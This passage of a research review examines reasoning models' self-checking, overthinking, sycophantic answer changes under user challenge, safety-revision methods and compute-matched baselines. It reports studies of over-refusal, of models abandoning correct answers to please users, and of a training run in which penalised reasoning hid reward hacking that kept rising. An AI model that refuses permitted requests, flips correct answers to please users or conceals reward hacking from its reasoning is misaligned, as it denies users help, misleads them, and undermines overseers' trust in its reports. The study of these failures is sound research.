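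The guesses were often wrong. DeepSeek-R1 solved 76.7% of AIME 2024 with reasoning, but its most common direct answers were right only 3.3% of the time. Dang and colleagues then split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. Across three models and three tests, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer for the half with the larger gap. In the cases they examined more closely, models wrote about the same amount before reaching a first answer whatever the gap, and the extra text came afterward, so harder questions don't easily explain the difference.

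To test whether the guess caused the extra checking, the researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on statements about letter-counting questions and then asked it those questions. Where the model's guesses had been close to its reasoned answers, they trained it on false statements. Its reasoning then averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other questions. Where the guesses had been far off, training on true statements reduced the average from 601 tokens to 412. This is good evidence that a wrong first impression prolongs reasoning. The false statements also lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%, so a wrong first impression can persist through the reasoning and affect the final answer.

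In another test, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer. The text after that answer became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting but rose on the harder tests, including from 11 to 14 correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2025, largely because the model got stuck in fewer loops. They argue that rereading the question leads the model back to its original guess. But deleting the question also removes information the model would need for a proper check, so this test gives less clear evidence than the one with false statements. All their tasks had numerical or multiple-choice answers.

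Training can reward unnecessary checks too, because GRPO applies a reply's advantage to every token in it. If the model reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens and then checks it for another 1,000, a positive advantage encourages the last 1,000 just as it does the first 3,000. Forced Rethinking can likewise reinforce checks that changed nothing.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect while training Qwen3-4B-Base in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. Among replies to the same question, correct ones repeated their answers slightly more often than incorrect ones. Repetition therefore tended to appear in replies with a positive advantage, even if it did nothing to make them correct. As training continued, words associated with checking became more common before and after the first correct answer.

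Their remedy, Dynamic Rollout Editing, changes the training replies:

1. A program finds the first sentence by which the trace contains the right answer, according to the answer key.
2. Starting there, it tries adding "Final Answer" after successive sentences until the model finishes with the same right answer. This avoids cutting a calculation in half.
3. It deletes the rest of the reasoning and has the model write its visible reply again.
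4. A shortened reply that is still right scores 1, a right reply that the program didn't shorten scores 0, and a wrong reply scores −1.

The original and shortened replies begin with the same reasoning. The program excludes this shared part of the original from the update so that training doesn't penalize the reasoning that led to the answer.

Wei and colleagues tried the method on three Qwen3 models and five tests of maths, science and coding. Average reasoning length fell by 22% to 28%, mostly because the models wrote less after first reaching the right answer. Average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 72.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 63.6% to 63.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. It fell from 80.8% to 79.8% for the 30-billion-parameter model, though ordinary GRPO lowered it further, to 78.7%.

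The editing program had the correct answers, so it deleted only checks with no error left to fix. The trained models had no answer key during the tests, yet they kept most or all of their accuracy with much less checking, so many of the checks were evidently unnecessary. Wei and colleagues trained the models only on maths problems, and the reduction in checking was smaller on coding problems.

### Repeating a mistake while describing it

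Unlike maths problems, which have one right answer, many real tasks have many acceptable answers that must all follow certain rules. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy an existing question.

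The models wrote four questions per session, and three judge models identified the ones that broke a rule. The model that wrote the questions then explained the failures, wrote itself some advice and tried again. Unlike the unprompted checks in a reasoning trace, this rethink step was requested and involved outside help.

The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1% after revision, but replacing the failed questions at the same 23% success rate would have raised it to about 41%. When the models invented questions from scratch, they reached 28.1%, less than the 31% expected from another equally good attempt. They did better when adapting existing trick questions, reaching 60.2% compared with an expected 49%. Only failed questions went back for revision, so the models had no chance to spoil a valid one.

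Among the second attempts that failed, 85.4% broke the same rule as before. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a match 74.7% of the time, so the observed rate was about 11 points above chance. Asking only for replacements worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Having the model explain its failure worked somewhat better.

OpenAI's o4-mini produced a fluent check that failed. It chose a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake and wrongly stated that the riddle wasn't part of the test. On its second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again. Human ratings agreed only moderately with those of the judge models, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the error in this exchange is clear without a rater.

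### Checks before the first full answer

Kang and colleagues' method counts reflections only after the first candidate answer. If a model fixes a wrong sign in its algebra before reaching an answer, the method counts the correction as part of the first try. This is a serious limitation, because most of the reasoning happens before that point. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote nearly 11,000 tokens before its first candidate answer.

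"First answer" can therefore mean two different things. It can mean a direct answer like those in Dang and colleagues' work, which are guesses made with no written reasoning and which reasoning models overturn very often. It can also mean the first candidate answer in a trace, which models seldom overturn because it comes after long work that may already include many corrections. The tests described at the start, which inserted errors into unfinished reasoning, also show that models can recover from errors before they commit to an answer.

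The method in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) can find some of these earlier changes. A judge model labels whether a trace switches approach, for example from factoring numbers into primes to using Euclid's algorithm, and people label some of the same traces for comparison. The method doesn't require a candidate answer, but it would miss a small arithmetic correction within one approach.

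### Is a confirming check evidence?

A check can be useful even when the answer doesn't change, if it gives a good reason to trust the answer. That depends on how often the model confirms wrong answers. Suppose 80% of first answers are right, and the model confirms 98% of the right ones. If it also confirms 80% of the wrong ones, a confirmed answer has an 83% chance of being right, barely better than the 80% before the check. If it confirms only 30% of the wrong ones, the chance is 93%.

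Many checks may be closer to the first case. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had two Qwen3 models answer multiple-choice questions directly and then again with full reasoning. Between 26% and 62% of the initially wrong answers stayed the same, depending on the model and test. Some of these matches would occur by chance, but the results show that a second answer from the same model isn't independent of the first.

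Shen and Yao also took cases where Qwen3-8B gave one answer partway through its reasoning and another at the end, and asked the model to choose between them, with the labels removed and the order balanced. The model still picked the later answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose correctly in 6.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and never on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. We calculate from the published accuracies that when exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the later one about 63% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 47% on MuSR, so on MuSR changing the answer was about as likely to hurt as to help.

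A check is more informative if it uses a different method from the original solution, as the checks in S2R's training examples do. Shen and Yao went further. When a model's middle and final answers disagreed, they had three other models answer the question without seeing either answer. This raised average accuracy by 3.05 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.45 for Qwen3-8B. At least one of the three other models was much larger than these two, so its extra knowledge may explain part of the gain.

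### Does the written check determine the answer?

When a model writes a check and then gives a new answer, the check may not explain why the answer changed. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning given for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning given for matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. Plausible written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what caused an answer. The reasoning may still have affected the answers, because similarity scores can miss a single decisive step.

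Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning more than how it behaves. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run outside any production model. In that run, a penalty affected what the model wrote in its reasoning about reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

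Google's example is about shortcuts, but the same caution applies to a developer who rewards or penalizes phrases such as "let me check". Doing so may change how often those phrases appear without changing the repair rate, so the developer has to compare the answers before and after the check.

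## Does revision improve conduct as well as accuracy?

A rethink step can also check a draft for harm, bias, dishonesty or needless refusal. The model compares its draft with a rule instead of redoing a calculation, then keeps the draft, changes it or declines to answer. These revisions are harder to evaluate than corrections to maths answers, because many different replies may be acceptable and a model can make its replies safer by making them less useful, for example by refusing every request.

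Evaluators need to measure both how often a model responds safely to harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both for DeepSeek-V3 in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*. When they added an instruction to put safety first, the model's share of safe replies to disguised harmful requests rose from 35% to 80%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 93% to 81%.

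The value of a check also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and all ten lead to unsafe drafts. If a check fixes nine of those drafts but turns 2% of the good ones into refusals, it prevents nine harmful replies and causes about 20 needless refusals. That is a good trade if the nine replies would have helped someone build a weapon, but not if they would only have been rude.

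### Revision that produces training data

An early and influential method used revision to prepare training data, so it doesn't have to run when a user asks a question. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed it at Anthropic. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful:

1. The model answers a request written to provoke a harmful reply.
2. A program asks the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply.
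3. The program asks it to rewrite the reply without that content.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions, each guided by one of 16 written principles picked at random.
5. The program drops the critiques, pairs each request with its revised replies, and trains a new model on these pairs and on ordinary helpful replies.

In a second phase, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices helped supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The finished model can answer without writing a critique first.

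Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision. Helpfulness scores fell, but a score combining the two rose. When the researchers read examples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when asked for a revision without a critique. The revision request already included an instruction to remove all harmful content, which may have been enough. That instruction implies that the draft is harmful. This was reasonable here because a helpful-only model was answering requests chosen to provoke harm, but most drafts on an ordinary chat service contain nothing to remove.

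### Drafting a reply in order to judge it

Cao and colleagues' method, Answer-Then-Check, runs when the user makes a request. The model first writes a short summary of the answer it would give, then analyses whether that summary breaks a safety policy, and finally writes either a full answer or a refusal. The summary and analysis sit inside a "safety check" tag, and the user sees only what follows it. The model drafts first because a user can disguise the purpose of a request, but the answer usually reveals it.

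To teach this format, the researchers built 80,426 examples, 56% of them harmless requests. Many of these resembled disguised harmful requests, so the model couldn't learn to refuse everything that looked suspicious. For requests about self-harm, the examples end in a supportive reply, because a flat refusal could make things worse.

The researchers first trained two small models to imitate the examples. They trained a further version with reinforcement learning, rewarding safe summaries, safe final replies and not refusing harmless requests. The table also includes models trained on a larger set of similar requests without the check. All figures are averages. Some of the harmful requests are plain and others are disguised, and the general tests cover maths, coding and academic knowledge.

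| Model and training | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 65.3% | 93.3% | 61.9% |
| Trained without the check | 84.9% | 92.3% | 54.5% |
| Answer-Then-Check, imitation | 95.8% | 95.0% | 59.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 99.6% | 96.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 53.0% | 92.9% | 78.0% |
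| Trained without the check | 78.6% | 91.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer-Then-Check, imitation | 95.5% | 94.5% | 75.5% |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 96.0% | 76.1% |

Both models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, so they didn't gain safety by refusing more. The improvement came on disguised harmful requests. On plain ones, the original Llama already replied safely 98.7% of the time, as did the version trained by imitation.

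Cao and colleagues say that the models kept their general ability, but the average scores they report fell by about 2 to 4 points. Scores fell further, by about 6 to 7 points, after training without the check, so the check itself is probably not the main cause. The check did make replies longer, with Qwen's average reply on maths problems growing from 550 to 911 tokens. The average was only 600 for a version that also learned to skip the check on ordinary questions.

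It isn't clear how much of the extra gain from reinforcement learning comes from better checking. The reward also favours a safe summary, so the model learns to write safer drafts, which leave fewer problems for the check to find. Safer drafts are also useful in practice, because an unsafe summary would be dangerous if the software failed to hide it.

Work in 2026 has continued to put safety checks inside the reasoning. A template in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) instructs the model to check its proposed answer for compliance, correctness and helpfulness, cite the relevant policy, and then refuse, comply, or give a partial answer within the policy. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines a reply as safe if a verification function finds that it complies with a set of written specifications. Under such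 a definition, a needless refusal counts as safe unless the specifications forbid it, so a high safety score would still need to be read alongside a separate count of the harmless requests the model answered.

### Better replies without better judgement

Revision can also reduce bias and toxicity, but a better score doesn't prove that the model recognised what was wrong. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, gave small models questions about people from different social groups. The text never contained enough information to answer them, so the right response was always to say that the answer was unknown. The researchers then told the models, over several rounds, not to rely on stereotypes.

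Revision made Mistral-7B's responses less biased and less toxic. On questions about age, the model gave the unbiased answer 58.6% of the time at first, 87.0% after revision, and 99.3% when it also wrote out its reasoning. On a separate writing task, its toxicity score fell from 0.053 to 0.043 with its own revisions and to 0.022 with feedback from another model.

The researchers then tested whether Mistral could tell good replies from bad ones. For four of six kinds of bias, it was worse at naming the group a question stereotyped when its prompt included the self-correction text. Its revisions also reduced toxicity more often than it correctly picked the less toxic of two of its own replies, so it could improve a reply without reliably recognising the improvement.

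A model could also score higher on the bias questions merely by becoming more reluctant to answer, since "unknown" was always right. A fair test would also need questions where the text does give the answer, to see whether the model still gives it.

A revised version of the paper also covers a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the results were similar. This is some evidence that learning to reason at length doesn't solve the problem. But all the tested models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to today's much larger models.

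### When a check acts as social pressure

A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" looks like a neutral request to check, but a model can also treat it as a sign that the user is unhappy. Models often give way to users at the expense of the truth, a tendency known as sycophancy. In a two-call template, the rethink request usually arrives as a user message, so an automatic check looks much the same as a question from a doubtful user.

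Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a summary matched its source. A simulated user then challenged each answer, right or wrong, and the model could confirm or change it. If the reply was unclear, the user asked for a final answer. The researchers left out tasks on which a model had done little better than guessing.

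Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Every model lost accuracy. The size of the loss depended heavily on the wording:

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | −8.1 |
| A claim to have a PhD and to disagree | 43.9% | −17.9 |
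| A claim that a teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | −22.9 |

Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" nearly tripled the loss, although the added phrase gave the models no information about the question. The models did change wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes weren't random.

Laban and colleagues suspected that users in training conversations mostly challenge wrong answers, so they trained Mistral-7B on synthetic conversations in which the model confirmed its answer half the time and corrected it the other half. Their best version cut the average loss in accuracy from 9.5 to 3.8 points. Versions trained on only one task lost more accuracy than the original model, even though they almost entirely stopped apologising. The researchers also warn that a model that never changes its answer would show no loss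 on this test but would be useless at correcting itself.

### Do newer models still give way?

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four newer models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer in two separate ways. The table shows how many answers were right, with the numbers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong in brackets.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
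|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (7 repaired, 2 spoiled) | 166 (11 repaired, 14 spoiled) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (6 repaired, 72 spoiled) | 114 (11 repaired, 30 spoiled) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (10 repaired, 9 spoiled) | 49 (11 repaired, 93 spoiled) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (12 repaired, 6 spoiled) | 77 (18 repaired, 14 spoiled) |

Asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon more than half of its right answers but barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave up 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that a wording that is safe for one model is safe for another. Claude's stated confidence was generally higher when it was right, but it still abandoned right answers, which is another reason for caution about prompts that tell a model to revise based on its confidence.

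These comparisons don't separate the effect of the challenge from the changes a model would make if simply asked again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separates them by replaying each conversation with the challenge deleted. In a set of everyday moral judgements, an opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the replay, while a mild challenge with no stated opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposing opinion added 13 points and the mild challenge added 22.

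On arithmetic questions, pressure sometimes led to a real check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15% of replies when it wasn't challenged, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the recalculated replies were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Huang and Zhang therefore argue against reporting only how often a model changes its answer, since that figure doesn't distinguish between these two behaviours.

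Whether a model gives in to a user seems to depend more on whether it can check the claim than on how hard the user pushes. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, had a simulated user push a wrong answer, or a preferred choice, for three turns. With reasoning switched off, eight current models ended up adopting it in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, 29.7% about hard logic puzzles and 77.0% about personal choices. On the hard puzzles, they gave in in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could.

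At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never gave in on puzzles or equations. Reasoning helped less with personal choices, which have no answer to verify. Claude endorsed the user's choice 25.2% of the time, down from 44.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed it about 90% of the time.

A reasoning model may reach the right conclusion and then give the user a different answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) looked at the first time a model's final answer became wrong under pressure. In about half of these cases on three test sets, the written reasoning still supported the right answer. On GSM8K, where the answer is the last step of the calculation, the figure was 32%. A check of the reasoning alone would miss this failure, so the check also needs to compare the reasoning with the answer the user will see.

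### Wording a check that doesn't accuse

The FlipFlop results also support neutral wording, which did the least damage in the five-wording test on BoolQ. A rethink step shouldn't imply that the draft is wrong.

Asking for criticism and then showing it to the model carries a similar risk. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven frontier models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers when shown an argument against them. Every model abandoned correct answers more often when told that the argument was its own, which is how many rethink templates present a critique.

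Neutral wording protects right answers, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to correct wrong ones. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, mostly tested small open models on short factual questions. Telling a model only that its answer was wrong led it to change right answers and corrected almost no wrong ones. Asking the model to answer again, and to change its answer only if sure it was wrong, changed very little. After one such request, 81 of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were still wrong. Repeating the request corrected two of them, while giving the model the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing.

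A request can follow Zhang's arithmetic prompt and allow a change only if the model identifies a concrete contradiction. It also shouldn't suggest an alternative answer, because the model might simply adopt it. An equivalent safety check would ask which rule, if any, the draft breaks and whether a refusal would withhold help the user could safely have.

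## What should a rethink template be compared with?

A rethink template can be compared with a direct answer, with ordinary chain-of-thought, and with other uses of the same amount of computing. The first comparison measures how much all the written reasoning helps, including the checking. The second uses the same instructions without the request to check, and measures what the rethink step adds to reasoning the model would have written anyway. The third tests whether the rethink step is a better use of the computing than the alternatives. Only the last two can show that the rethink step itself helps, because a template's whole gain over a direct answer may come from the reasoning in the draft.

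For any one model, the gain in accuracy over a direct answer has two parts:

rethink − direct = (rethink − chain-of-thought) + (chain-of-thought − direct)

The first bracket is the effect of the rethink step. On maths problems the second bracket is usually far larger, and its size depends on how the evaluator obtained the direct answer.

### Models that reason when told not to

A model asked for only the answer may still write out its reasoning first. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model was free to write out its reasoning, so the baseline could include some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

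To find out how much this matters, they gave 29 open models, with up to 35 billion parameters, the same questions in three ways:

- With chain-of-thought, the prompt added "Let's think step by step."
- For the *requested baseline*, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working, but the model could write more.
- For the *forced baseline*, the evaluators wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

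The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Because small changes in layout and wording affect accuracy, the researchers ran every condition under 24 prompt templates and averaged the results. They drew the templates at random, so some came up more than once.

One MATH-500 question involves dividing 10 by 2/3. A Qwen model told to leave out its working still included it, writing 84 tokens. When the evaluators opened the answer box for it, the model wrote 12 tokens and got the answer wrong. With chain-of-thought, it wrote 218 tokens and got the answer right.

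When asked for the answer alone, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of GSM8K questions, 43% of MATH-500 questions and 32% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. The share on GSM8K ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. Telling the models not to show any working under any circumstances lowered the GSM8K average only to a third of questions.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. A judge model read 2,525 of the requested answers and found a real step toward the solution in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. At most 1% of the short answers contained such a step. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

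Writing more helped the models. On the MATH-500 questions that drew long replies, 17.7% of forced answers were right, compared with 38.0% of requested answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers. For those questions, the baseline of requested answers therefore already included most of the benefit of chain-of-thought.

The measured gain from chain-of-thought can depend heavily on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. When asked for the answer alone, it still gave long replies to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over this requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. The 2.7-point gain understates how much the model benefits from written reasoning, because the model was already reasoning in writing on most questions in the requested baseline.

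The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most. Switching baselines reversed which model gained more from chain-of-thought in about one pair in five, while switching between two templates under the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs. These reversals can lead a team to use chain-of-thought on the wrong models. Suppose a team can use it on only a third of its models and runs the rest with a simple request for the answer. If the team picks that third by their gains over the forced baseline, the chosen models would gain 13 points less on average on MATH-500 than if it had picked by gains over the requested baseline.

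The requested baseline is the better guide for a developer who would otherwise just ask for the answer. But it is more sensitive to wording. Rewording the request reversed the order of 13% of the model pairs on GSM8K, compared with 1% under the forced baseline. The forced baseline removes written reasoning by starting the model's reply, but this can change the model's behaviour in other ways. One Qwen model showed its working in only 4% of its MATH-500 answers under the requested baseline, yet its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the evaluators began the reply for it.

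Reasoning models make it even harder to get a truly direct answer. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, "Think step by step" improved the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, improved by only about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly lower than it did when told to answer directly. That instruction presumably didn't switch off these models' built-in reasoning, so for them the experiment mostly compared reasoning with more reasoning. Ariel and colleagues note that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

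Applying Ariel and colleagues' chain-of-thought results to rethink templates is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a rethink template also gains from written reasoning. If a rethink template scored one point higher than chain-of-thought with Qwen4-Max, its gain over a direct answer would be 3.7 points on one baseline and 17.0 on the other, though the rethink step would have added one point in both cases. The direct-answer score doesn't affect a comparison of two templates on the same model, but it does affect comparisons of gains between models, or between papers that obtained their direct answers differently.

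### Correcting for long replies

Ariel and colleagues propose a simple correction for gains measured against different baselines. Let *w* be the share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens, C the accuracy with chain-of-thought, and F the accuracy of forced answers. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

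Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

C − requested accuracy = (1 − w) × (C − F)

A developer can therefore estimate the gain over the requested baseline by multiplying the gain over the forced baseline by 1 − *w*. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the estimate is 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Computing *w* requires only the lengths of the replies, not an answer key.

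The table shows how many pairs of models change order between the requested baseline and the forced baseline, before and after the correction. Strict scoring accepts only answers in the required box, while content scoring also accepts right answers written another way.

| Test and scoring | Pairs of models | Different order before correction | Different order after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, strict | 406 | 84 | 24 |
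| GSM8K, strict | 406 | 83 | 48 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict | 378 | 68 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, content | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, content | 406 | 84 | 88 |

The correction worked well on MATH-500 and moderately well on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard it helped only with content scoring, because many of the requested short answers lacked the box, and strict scoring marked them wrong whether or not the model had reasoned. It failed on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added a median of only 0.7 points there, so tiny differences were enough to reorder the models.

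A developer could use *w* to judge how much reasoning a direct baseline contains before comparing it with a rethink template. The formula does not measure the effect of the rethink step. To measure that, the developer would need to compare the template with chain-of-thought.

### A weak first prompt

A comparison with chain-of-thought is fair only if the first prompt is as good as the revision prompt. Huang and colleagues showed why by rerunning Self-Refine's test of writing text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt didn't clearly ask for all the concepts, but the feedback prompt asked the model to identify any missing ones.

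Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, asking GPT-3.5 for a paragraph that included all the concepts. They scored the text by how many concepts it covered.

| First prompt | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine's original | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added sentence | 81.8 | 75.1 |

With the original prompt, revision raised the score by 8.1 points and took seven calls to the model instead of one. Adding the sentence to the prompt raised the score by 28.8 points with a single call, and revision then lowered that higher score by 6.7 points. Most of the apparent self-correction came from stating the full task only after the first answer.

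In the original test, the person who wrote the feedback prompt already knew the requirement and could have put it in the first prompt. The test therefore can't be defended on the grounds that real users write vague prompts and a revision step can make up for them, though that is a reasonable argument for a step that works out what the user probably wanted. Huang and colleagues recommend describing the task completely in the first prompt and putting equal effort into both prompts.

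The first prompt should also allow as much reasoning as the revision prompt, which it didn't in some of the tests described earlier. A good control for a rethink template is the same template with only the request to check removed, so that the examples, format instructions and room to write stay the same.

### Spending the same computing another way

Even when both prompts are equally good, a rethink template usually makes the model write more, and there are other ways that writing more can raise accuracy. The standard one is *self-consistency*, in which a program samples several independent answers to the same question and takes the most common one. It needs no critique or special prompt.

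Self-consistency, which samples many answers and picks the most common, works when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the most common answer in a large sample will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, it will almost always win the vote. Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes consistently, which is one reason to hope that revision might do better.

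Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test set, with two rounds of debate after the initial answers, which produced nine responses per question. A single response was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses per question | Self-consistency | Debate |
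|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

A vote among nine responses got 88.2%, while debate, which also used nine responses, got 83.0%, or about 69 fewer questions right. Debate did better than a single response, but only slightly better than a vote among three, and its second round didn't improve the score. Comparing the methods by number of responses also favors debate, because it ignores the extra computation each copy of the model needed to read the others' answers as well as the question.

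The same accounting applies when a model revises its own work. Suppose a question is 100 tokens long, an answer takes 300, a critique takes 150, and each request to criticise or revise takes 20 tokens. The token counts for one revised answer are as follows.

| Call | Tokens the model reads | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 100 | 300 |
| Critique | 420 | 150 |
| Revised answer | 590 | 300 |
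| Total | 1,110 | 750 |

An independent answer requires reading 100 tokens and writing 300. The revised answer costs as much as 2.5 independent answers if only written tokens count, and as much as 4.65 if all tokens count equally. Reading is usually cheaper than writing, so a realistic figure is between the two.

The difference matters because a vote between two answers is no better on average than a single answer. If the two disagree, the vote is tied and gives no basis for choosing between them. Voting starts to help with three or more answers. An equal-computing comparison is therefore a harder test for long loops of critique and revision than for short checks. If a tagged reply adds a 50-token check that approves the draft, the check uses only a sixth as many tokens as another answer, and the relevant comparison is with chain-of-thought.

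### Recent tests at equal cost

Recent comparisons mostly favour independent answers over revised ones for models not specially trained to revise. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. For each question, Mirzaei counted all the tokens the model generated under each method, including critiques, and looked up the accuracy of self-consistency at the same token count.

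With the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, three rounds of Self-Refine used an average of 1,374 tokens per GSM8K question. One sampled chain of reasoning used 285, so Self-Refine used as many tokens as 4.8 chains. Mirzaei estimated the accuracy of a vote among 4.8 answers from the results for four and six.

| Model and test | One chain-of-thought | Self-Refine | Self-consistency at Self-Refine's cost |
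|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine scored the same as one chain-of-thought while using about five or six times as many tokens. A vote using the same number of tokens as Self-Refine scored between 3.6 and 6.3 points higher, a loss that would be missed if Self-Refine were compared only with one chain-of-thought. With only 150 questions per test, the size of each difference is uncertain, but the vote scored higher in all six rows.

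Mirzaei compared seven methods. None was reliably better than self-consistency given equal compute, and in 10 of the 36 comparisons the method was reliably worse. Reflexion, one of the seven, makes the model try again only if it marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked all its answers correct, so Reflexion always kept the first chain-of-thought and scored about as well as a single chain-of-thought.

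Another test isolates the effect of the model's judgement. Mirzaei had each model write eight answers and choose the best, then compared that choice with the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer did better by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models, but by only 1 or 2 points at 7 billion parameters, too little to distinguish from chance. Because the model's judgement improved with size, we can't infer from these results how much worse its choice would do in larger models.

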